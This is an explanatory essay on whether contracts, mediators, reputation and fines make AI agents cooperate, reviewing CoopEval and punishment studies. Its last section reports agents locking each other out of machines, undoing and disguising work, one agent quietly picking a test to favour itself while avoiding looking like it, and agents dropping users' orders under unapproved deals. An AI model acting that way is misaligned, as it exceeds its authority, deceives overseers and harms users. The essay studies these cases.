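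The traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, resembles two shops undercutting each other. In CoopEval's version, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Two players who both say 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by saying 4 instead. If both expect this, 3 becomes the better choice, and then 2, so they end up with 2 each.

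### What each mechanism changes

Repetition is the simplest mechanism. After each round, the same players meet again with probability 0.8, well above the threshold of 1/2 for sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Under the reputation mechanism, players meet new partners each round and see a record of what those partners did in the last three rounds. In the shallow version, the record shows only the partner's own games. The deep version adds what the partner's opponents had done before those games, and what those opponents' own opponents had done before that. A player who sees that Carla defected against Dan can therefore check whether Dan deserved it.

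A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. The plan that works in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The table shows what a player earns under this plan.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates alone | Partner defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
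| **Cooperate alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect alone** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than defecting if the other player delegates too. The mediator must defect on behalf of a lone delegator, because if it cooperated, the other player could defect and earn 3.

A contract moves points between the players according to what they do. Suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player *t*. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − *t* instead of 3, while cooperating still earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns *t*, while defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. In both cases, cooperating is better when

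*t* > 1.

*Get It in Writing* (2022), an earlier study of contracts between agents that learn from rewards, uses a payment of 1.5 as an example. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, that payment would produce these results:

| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 2 each | 1.5 each |
| **Seller defects** | 1.5 each | 1 each |

Each player now gains half a point by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything. The necessary payment depends on how much a player can gain by defecting. It is only 0.5 in the public goods game, but more than 10 in the trust game, where a partner who keeps everything can gain 10.

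The contract makes players pay for defecting but doesn't forbid it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) favours such transfers over contracts that dictate behaviour, which can be harder to write and enforce. However, some benefits can't be transferred. Both players must agree to the contract because earlier theoretical work showed that players who can only promise payments unilaterally will not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

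Each model in CoopEval proposed a mediator or contract, rather than being given a good one, and the players then voted for as many of the proposals as they liked. The game used the proposal with the most votes, though players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation between selfish players, given enough future rounds and a deep enough record for the mechanisms that depend on them. However, everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect one mechanism to do much better than another.

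### Contracts and mediators did best

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates fully.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| **Repetition** | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 | 59 |
| **Reputation, shallow** | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 | 32 |
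| **Reputation, deep** | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 23 |
| **Mediation** | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 | 70 |
| **Contract** | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. Some of this cooperation came from randomising to "stay unpredictable", even after the model had identified one action as best. GPT-4o earned an average of 0.72 in the prisoner's dilemma, less than each player would get if both defected.

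Contracts and mediation did best on average, but much of their lead over repetition comes from two games. Repetition was almost as good in the prisoner's dilemma and better than both in the trust game. It did badly in the public goods game, where refusing to contribute also hurts innocent players. The margins of error for the averages also overlap, so the order of contracts, mediation and repetition is less certain than the gap between these three and having no mechanism.

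Mediation fell behind contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. Models also found some mechanisms hard to design. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing the best choice whatever the other players did. In the trust game, 83% of Claude's proposals could support cooperation, compared with 50 to 67% for the other models, perhaps because the payment has to be much larger. Voting helped because one good proposal was often enough for everybody. In most games, all players approved at least one proposal 70 to 90% of the time.

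A high average payoff can hide an unequal split. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 earned an average of 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated fully, while Claude earned 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Claude's results varied enormously between runs, but a high group total would still be little help to a user whose agent signed such a contract.

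*GT-HarmBench* (2026) also found large differences between models in how much contracts, payments, penalties, messages and a mediator helped. The average improvement ranged from 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2 on a 0-to-1 score for choosing what was best for the group. GPT-5 Mini scored well in absolute terms, so it probably had less room to improve.

### Changing partners

Average scores were 59 under repetition, 32 under shallow reputation and 23 under deep reputation. In the traveller's dilemma, players with reputations did slightly worse than players without any mechanism.

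In the first round with reputation, all models except the Gemini models free rode or undercut between 50% and 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Later on, players defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which left little reason to earn a good record.

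A few defectors may be enough to break down cooperation across a population when agents keep changing partners. This could help explain why gossip worked much better in ALIGN, where all the agents in a group ran on the same model. ALIGN's agents also had more to gain, because help was worth five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma.

The deep record seems to have confused the players. Each entry contains other players' histories, which contain further histories, and all of these appear in the prompt as a branching list. In the prisoner's dilemma, scores under both versions were highest when the record covered only two rounds.

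*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that some models cooperate less when they see longer histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round, 95% when it saw three and 25% when it saw 80. Five other models' cooperation rates hardly changed. CoopEval's records went back only three rounds, so length alone is unlikely to explain its results.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff under shallow reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This result is harder to explain, because a good record should be worth more when the game is likely to last longer. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium reasoning, so they apparently knew what kind of argument to make but didn't follow it correctly.

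### When better earners become more common

Users may switch from models that earn little to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do well become more common. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. If a model has share *x* and would earn an average of *u* against the current population, its share becomes proportional to

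*x*·e^(0.1*u*)

in the next step. The computer then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1, recalculates what each model would earn against the new population, and repeats this 1,000 times.

For example, suppose two models each start with half the population, and one always earns 2 while the other always earns 1. The first has 52.5% of the population after one step and about 95% after 30. In the actual simulation, a model's advantage can shrink or reverse as the population changes. Qwen3 had the second-highest earnings at the start of one public goods game with contracts, but the second-lowest at the end, after other models had become rare.

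Without a mechanism, this process lowered the average score from 7 to 2, as more cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out. With a mechanism, it raised the average from 59 to 99 under repetition, from 70 to 100 under mediation and from 80 to almost 100 under contracts, because models that wasted chances to cooperate now earned less and died out.

This is encouraging because it suggests that competition for profit can favour cooperation under the right rules. But the models in the simulation don't change their behaviour, and no new ones enter. The high scores show that some of the six models cooperate well with each other once the rest have gone. A developer could still train a model to exploit a particular contract, and Tewolde and colleagues leave specially trained agents to future work. They also could not apply the method to reputation, which did worst in the mixed population.

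### Who enforces the contract?

In CoopEval, the software that runs the game sees every action and moves the points, so no player can withhold points it owes. Scores can also fall below zero, so no player can run out of points. A real contract needs someone who can find out what happened and collect what is owed.

Suppose that whoever judges the contract finds against a defector with probability *q*, and wrongly finds against a cooperator with probability *e*. Cooperating still costs 1 point, but it lowers the expected payment from *qt* to *et*. It is therefore the better choice only if

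(*q* − *e*)*t* > 1.

If the judge catches half of all defectors and wrongly blames a tenth of cooperators, the payment must exceed 2.5, which is more than an honest trader earns from the deal. If the judge is as likely to blame a cooperator as a defector, no payment is large enough. A courier can confirm that a parcel arrived, but perhaps not that the bicycle inside had a sound frame.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested two ways of enforcing an agreement. Two agents move across a board and pay a coloured chip for each square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. Models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

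In one version, a judge model turned the agents' negotiation into structured data listing who would pay for which square. Both agents had to accept it, and the game made the payments automatically. In the other version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether it covered the next move. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with the structured-data contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contract.

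The judge was not the main problem, and the coded and ordinary-language contracts covered about the same number of squares. Neither kind usually covered everything the agents needed, but agents with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional deals, often because they thought the contract was enough. Wyse and colleagues also warn that coded contracts may do less well in changeable conditions, when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

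Contracts can also take too much effort. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that each produced one good and needed two others. They gradually added programs that always cheated, until these made up almost half the traders. Over 200 rounds, the honest agents earned an average of 1,556 with a mediator, 1,209 with only communication and 1,130 with contracts. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without them. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice as much as one traded unit.

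These results do not directly contradict CoopEval. Agents in the market met the same neighbours repeatedly and could see how those neighbours had treated them, so even the version without a formal mechanism gave them reasons to be honest. A contract for every trade is also more work than one vote at the start of a game. Ng and Shen ran each version only once. When they replaced the simple cheats with language-model saboteurs, the crudest attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14.0% and the most damaging lowered them by 13.3%. Chance could account for much of either change, and perhaps for the small gap between contracts and communication.

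In the most damaging attack, saboteurs mentioned real trades and added claims about motives, for instance that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Honest agents could check the trades in a public record but not the motives. In the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the simple cheats. A mediator can guarantee that both sides deliver what they agreed, but only once they have agreed on a trade.

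### Who vouches for the mediator?

Using a mediator requires trust too. Suppose a mediator is honest with probability *m* and otherwise secretly works for the other player. An agent that delegates gets 2 from an honest mediator and nothing from a dishonest one, which cooperates on the agent's behalf while the other player defects. The agent would get 1 by defecting without the mediator, so delegating to a mediator that the partner also uses is worthwhile only if 2*m* > 1, meaning the mediator is more likely than not to be honest.

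This can still be an improvement, because checking one mediator is easier than checking hundreds of strangers. An escrow service partly fills this role by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive. But a mediator has to control whatever the players might withhold. Software can easily hold a payment, but someone has to store and inspect physical goods such as a bicycle.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises comparisons of mechanisms for largely ignoring what the mechanisms cost. Both CoopEval and Ng and Shen's market provide mediators for free. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who use a mediator each gain 1 point compared with mutual defection, so neither would pay a fee of more than 1 point.

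A mediator can also help sellers run a cartel. If two petrol stations let the same mediator set their prices, it could keep both prices high as long as both stations subscribed and start a price war if either left. Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion, but their benchmark cannot detect the harm collusion does to third parties because the games include none.

### Better rules or better agents?

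Developers could instead train agents to care about others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. If the agent values a point for its partner at *w* times a point for itself, it cooperates when 2*w* > 1, even if nobody is watching and no contract exists.

Tewolde and colleagues object that this relies on developers and users who want their agents to behave well. Someone who cares only about profit can choose a selfish agent, and an agent that always cooperates will earn nothing when it meets one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* makes the same argument but accepts that training and prompts can help when people choose to use them. Users may also have good reasons to want an agent that takes their side. For example, Wyse and colleagues say that an agent with access to its user's bank account should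 not give the money to charity or accept a bad deal because the other side asked politely.

Training does not have to produce an agent that cooperates with everyone. *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems* (*Management Science*, 2023) trained neural networks to play the trust game against each other repeatedly, without data about people. Under certain conditions, the networks learned to trust and to repay trust in ways that resembled human behaviour. This was an early sign that agents could learn such behaviour by trial and error.

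Ordinary reward training may make language models less cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic when they trained with other agents. A method that accounts for how the other agents learn produced models that earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. The tests covered three two-player games, so the results may not hold in a market with many strangers.

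The strongest argument for dispositions concerns situations that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that when contracts cannot distinguish all the relevant future circumstances, no common mechanism can eliminate all the loss of welfare. They argue that agents which also value others' welfare can help where mechanisms are insufficient. For example, a contract to sell a bicycle might cover a cracked frame but not a loose brake cable. A selfish seller who notices the loose cable just before sending the bicycle has no reason to tighten it, but one who cares a little about the buyer might do so.

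Zhijing Jin is an author of both this paper and CoopEval. With an overlapping group, she has also presented a workshop poster in which Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that "aligned individuals are not enough" and that groups of agents need deliberate design. These positions are compatible, and the contract calculation shows why. If an agent puts a weight *w* on its partner's points, it will cooperate when

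*t* > (1 − 2*w*)/(1 − *w*).

A completely selfish agent needs a payment of more than 1. An agent with a weight of 1/4, which is too low to make it cooperate without a contract, needs only 2/3. Dispositions too weak to guarantee cooperation can therefore still help contracts work with smaller payments or less reliable judges.

A designer relying on this would need to know the agents' dispositions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes identifying which properties of agents lead to good or bad outcomes in groups, then testing agents for them. Such tests could guide developers and regulators, but a trader would also need some assurance that the agent it meets is the one that passed.

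## Artificial agents given the power to punish

In CoopEval, software collected the payment from any agent that broke a contract. Other researchers have left punishment to the agents, which must decide, as the students in Zurich did, whether to pay for a fine and whom to fine. The first of these studies used small neural networks that learned by trial and error, and later ones used language models.

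### Learning to enforce a rule

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020; later version 2022) describes a simple video game in which eight agents at a time moved around a grid of berries in 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. About 100 time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, its reward for each further berry fell to 1 point. The agents learned by reinforcement, so they became more likely to repeat actions that led to points and less likely to repeat those that led to losses. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had usually eaten other berries and could hardly tell which one had caused it.

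Groups that played without any rules never learned to avoid the poison. In other groups, an agent that ate a poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the other agents. Any agent could give up 20 points to fire a beam that took 35 from its target. Hitting an agent whose colour had changed also earned the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15, much as accusers in Castellón received a third of the fine.

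A fine is easier to learn from than poison because it can arrive sooner. The agents valued a point 1% less for each step they had to wait, so a loss 100 steps away counted for 37% of its size, while a fine ten steps away counted for 90%.

A third set of groups had an additional, pointless rule that marked agents for eating berries of one harmless colour. These agents spent less time poisoned, and in the middle of training they earned more than groups with only the useful rule, even though every successful punishment lost the group 20 points overall. Marked agents looked the same whichever berry they had eaten, so the pointless rule gave everyone more practice at spotting and hitting them. Some groups with only the useful rule later relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, but no group with both rules did.

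The advantage in earnings disappeared later in training. The game also supplied the rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them. An agent that left punishment to others missed a net gain of 15 points, which removed the problem of second-order free riders. The experiment therefore shows how practice can help agents learn to enforce a rule, but not why they would enforce it if doing so left them worse off.

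### Learning what a group disapproves of

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) had agents work out the rules for themselves. In one of its two games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries of one colour grew faster the more of the field they covered, so everyone gained if the group settled on a single colour. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all did better by eating than by planting. Each agent took on the colour it had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, which made free riders easy to see.

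Agents could punish each other with a beam. The first hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took away 10 of its points. A public record showed each time one agent had another in range, what the first agent saw, and whether it fired. Each agent trained a classifier network on this record to predict whether the group would punish somebody in a given scene.

The agent then received a bonus for hitting anyone its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for hitting anyone else. Suppose agents happen to hit grey agents slightly more often early in training. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus strengthens it, and free riding leads to more punishment.

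Groups with the classifier converged more on one colour and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They used the beam at least as often, so the improvement probably came from hitting different targets. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early chance patterns could establish a bad norm as easily as a good one.

Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the public record. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a while, because if it kept learning, earnings rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifier sees no more examples of punishment for it and forgets the rule.

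### Language models choose whether to allow fines

Language models learn ideas about fairness and punishment from human writing, so researchers can test whether they punish when they aren't rewarded for it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between a group with sanctions and a group without.

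Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round they chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Agents in a group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or fine other members. Each token spent on a reward gave a member one token, and each token spent on a fine took three away.

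| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Fines per reward | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
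| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The five entries at the bottom are reasoning models, and all contributed less than the four ordinary models. o1-mini gave nothing in the group without sanctions, writing that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff". That is correct for a selfish player, since nobody there could punish it. But the prompts contained no instruction to maximise earnings, so o1-mini adopted this goal by itself.

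The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" fits only some of them. The o1 models contributed 5 tokens or fewer in more than half of their decisions, but o3-mini at medium reasoning never gave that few and gave about 10 in nearly every round. o3-mini also contributed more at higher reasoning settings, the opposite of what the subtitle suggests. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each, so neither pattern is secure.

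The earnings show what the fines cost. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total, and rewards merely move tokens from one agent to another. Without fines, agents that contribute an average of *c* should therefore earn

40 + 0.6*c*.

Before fines, o3-mini agents at high reasoning would have earned 47.5 tokens each per round, but they ended up with 37.0, so fines must have destroyed about 10.6. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more, used almost no fines and earned the most of any model.

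All the models gave more rewards than fines, whereas people in the original experiment used 1.66 fines for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. But rewards can also deter free riding if members withhold them from free riders. In a group of seven full contributors, an agent that switches to contributing nothing keeps 20 tokens and loses 4.6 in returns, a gain of 15.4. The other six could cancel this gain by each spending one token on a fine, which would take 18 tokens from the free rider in total. They could also each give three reward tokens to every contributor and none to a free rider, so an agent that stopped contributing would lose 18 tokens in rewards. The averages do not show whether the agents withheld rewards from free riders in this way.

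Agents may also avoid fining each other when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated ten times about rules for each of three simulated environments. They never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another. They always left it to the simulation or an overseer to impose penalties, an arrangement that resembles the fund that fines free riders on a group's behalf.

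### Does reasoning weaken punishment?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the willingness to give and the willingness to punish separately. In their one-round public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or contribute them. The game doubled contributions and split them equally among the players, so a contributor got back only 50 points of their own 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

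The next experiments compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company. In one punishment game, the model had given its partner points and received nothing in return. In another, the model saw one stranger take points from another. In both games, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table shows how often models contributed or punished in 100 trials.

| | Contributed | Punished its own partner | Punished on a stranger's behalf |
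|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| **o1** | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0 | 79 | 100 |

A selfish player in these single-round games would neither contribute nor punish. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google moved toward both behaviors, but DeepSeek-R1 never contributed and always punished on a stranger's behalf. It resembled the people who would not match others' contributions but punished as much as those who would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it. With reasoning, it punished its own partner less often but punished on strangers' behalf more often. The evidence that reasoning reduced contributions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced punishment.

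Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback taught the models to give readily. They trace the selfish calculation to reasoning methods developed for games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but this link is speculative. A simpler explanation is that a model reasoning through a one-round game will work out that it ends up with the most points by keeping its own, and may take that as the answer unless told otherwise.

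GPT-4o and o1 agents also played for ten rounds in groups of four, some of which included both models. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free riding on them. GPT-4o then contributed less over time while o1 contributed somewhat more, and in groups with two of each, less than half of the agents' decisions were cooperative by the end. But these groups could not use fines, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o could have restrained o1 by punishing it.

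Reasoning models might be easier to deter than other models because they follow incentives more closely. In ALIGN, they helped often once gossip made helping worthwhile. In CoopEval's public goods game, newer models mostly free rode when there was no mechanism to encourage cooperation, but groups earned close to the maximum when a contract penalized free riders.

Deterrence also requires someone willing to carry out the punishment despite its cost. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave people and language models 60 decisions about whether to punish unfairness between two other players, and asked how they felt. It concluded that the models gave emotion more weight than cost. It is unclear what such reports of emotion mean in a machine, but a punisher that ignores the cost makes threats believable even in the last round. It may also waste a lot of resources, as o3-mini's agents seem to have done.

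### Fining the wrong agents

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, independent researcher Teo (2026) ran the game from the 16-city study, with and without its one-for-three fines, on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. The fines raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but the simulated agents contributed slightly less with fines at every model size.

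| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last round without fines | Last round with fines | Extra punishment per extra token contributed | Correlation between being fined and fining others next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **1.5** | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| **3** | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| **7** | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| **14** | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
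| **32** | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

With three of the models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge probably explains much antisocial punishment in people, but here agents that had just been fined were no more likely to fine others in the next round. The pattern appeared in the first round for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, before anybody had been fined. Teo describes this as a reflex to target the most conspicuous contributor. The 7-billion-parameter model does not fit this account, because its higher contributors received less punishment in the first round.

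Teo argues more broadly that these models do not adjust their strategy during a game. In level-*k* theory, a level-0 player chooses without considering what others will do, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo proposes that a model picks a level that suits the type of game and then keeps to it. A model that did this would learn little from a fine. Without fines, contributions from people in the comparison group fell by an average of 0.91 tokens each round, while the models' contributions held steady or rose. Even when told that it was playing the final round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

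Teo treats the finding about who gets punished as secondary and in need of replication, since it changed direction with model size and varied with the wording. Contributions also varied with the label for the fine. The 14-billion model contributed between 5.92 and 10.70 tokens in the last round, depending on whether the prompt called the fine a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The gap between those two figures is more than twice the fall in the table. The 7-billion model contributed 16.03 tokens when the prompt called the fine a fee, slightly more than it did without fines.

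The software also recorded a fine of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer. Teo thinks this had little effect on the slopes and correlations, but random zeros would tend to push both towards zero and could hide some retaliation.

These are small models by current standards, and the models in the other two studies were well behind the leaders of late 2026. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models from several providers played 38 games and tended to defect in a known last round. More capable models evidently take account of where they are in a game, so Teo's results are a poor guide to how they would respond to fines from other agents. CoopEval's contracts come closer to testing this on recent models, although software imposed the payments and the agents had agreed to them in advance.

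### What a fine needs in order to work

A fine changes an agent's conduct only if the agent notices it, connects it with its own action and cares about it. A reinforcement learning agent notices and cares about a fine because the fine enters the reward that shapes its later behaviour. Such an agent's main difficulty is working out which action caused the loss.

A language model usually does not learn in this way while it is playing. A fine can affect its next decision only if the fine appears in its input. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents saw only their own last five rounds, so they could not see a fine from six rounds earlier. The prompt that Teo prints for the fining decision lists that round's contributions and the price of a fine, but no fines from earlier rounds. If agents saw nothing else, they could not have taken revenge, so the lack of retaliation is little evidence of how they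 would behave if they were shown earlier fines.

The results for Teo's largest model suggest that agents also failed to connect fines with their own contributions. Contributing one more token cost an agent 0.6 tokens. If Teo measured punishment in fine points, each worth three tokens, the slope of −0.25 means that the extra token also saved the agent 0.75 tokens in fines. Contributing more would then have paid, yet contributions didn't rise. (If he measured it in tokens lost, the saving was only 0.25 and the fines were too small to deter.)

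Where high contributors received more fines, an agent that understood the pattern would have contributed less. This could explain the lower contributions from three of the models, but not from the 3-billion-parameter model, whose contributions fell the most even though its fines were unrelated to what agents gave. With a message such as "you lost 15 tokens because you contributed nothing", agents would not have to guess why they were fined.

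Agents can also learn from fines imposed on others, as they did in Vinitsky and colleagues' games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), language-model agents play public goods games with elected managers, and researchers can vary how visible punishments are. But knowing a rule does not give an agent a reason to obey it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) had agents infer norms from others' behaviour without sanctions, and left open what would motivate them to comply.

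Experiments with tokens can't easily show whether an agent cares about what it loses, because free riding earns the same tokens that fines take away. An agent that is indifferent to tokens has no reason to free ride. Researchers can also give the agent a motive in the prompt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a prompt that makes maximising the agent's personal score its "sole objective".

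Outside a game, a punishment may take away something different from what the agent gained by misbehaving. Suppose an agent takes up all the capacity of a shared server to finish a job sooner, and the other users charge its owner $50. If its training rewarded only finished jobs and its instructions don't mention costs, the agent may give the $50 no weight. Slowing its access to the server would interfere with the job itself. Similarly, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) found in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* that higher fines alone had little effect on reoffending among speeding drivers in Queensland, but that reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points when penalty points increased too.

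An agent that does care about money may treat the fine as a price worth paying, as some people do. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they took it as permission to be late. The paper tests whether AI agents follow rules because of the size of the penalty, because they accept the authority behind the rules, or because they see the rules as social norms. An agent that accepts a rule for either of the last two reasons may obey it even when nobody is watching, but putting a price on breaking the rule could weaken that habit, as it did with the parents.

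## AI agents in shared projects, markets and forums

In most experiments with fines, agents chose from a short list of moves, such as contributing or punishing. Agents that work on the same computers have many more ways to help or obstruct each other. In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which Claude agents shared software projects, markets and information. Anthropic was testing its own models and decided which results to publish, though many are unflattering. Independent evidence comes from simulations, a long-running project called the AI Village, and Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents.

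### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to each rewrite the same program in a different language, so at most one could succeed. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 of these episodes with each model. The company had seen similar behaviour in real use.

Every model in the test soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid each other's work, locked each other out of the machine and sometimes disguised what they were doing. They could see what had happened to their work but not why, and interference from an agent with different instructions looks much like an attack.

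Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

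The 98% figure is based only on how the episodes ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent first won by force, by locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. On a system that customers were using, the lockout might have caused damage before the truce.

Agents usually reached a truce after realising that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Asking was sensible because only the people who gave the orders could say which language they wanted.

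In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version ran best. Suppose there are three agents, each with a one in three chance of winning, that winning is worth *V*, and that fighting lowers each agent's payoff by *k*. A fight is then worth *V*/3 − *k* to each agent and a fair contest is worth *V*/3, so all three should prefer the contest. But each would also like to choose the test. One agent, working in the language Rust, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the others conceded, although nothing forced them to.

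The losing agents had given up their users' orders under a deal that no user had approved, so peace between agents is an incomplete measure of success. The truces were also between copies of one model, which may accept each other's apologies and proposals more readily than those of a rival company's agent.

### Whom to believe

Anthropic also tested whether agents can tell good information from bad. A listener had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the facts, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

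As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's route choices stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule.

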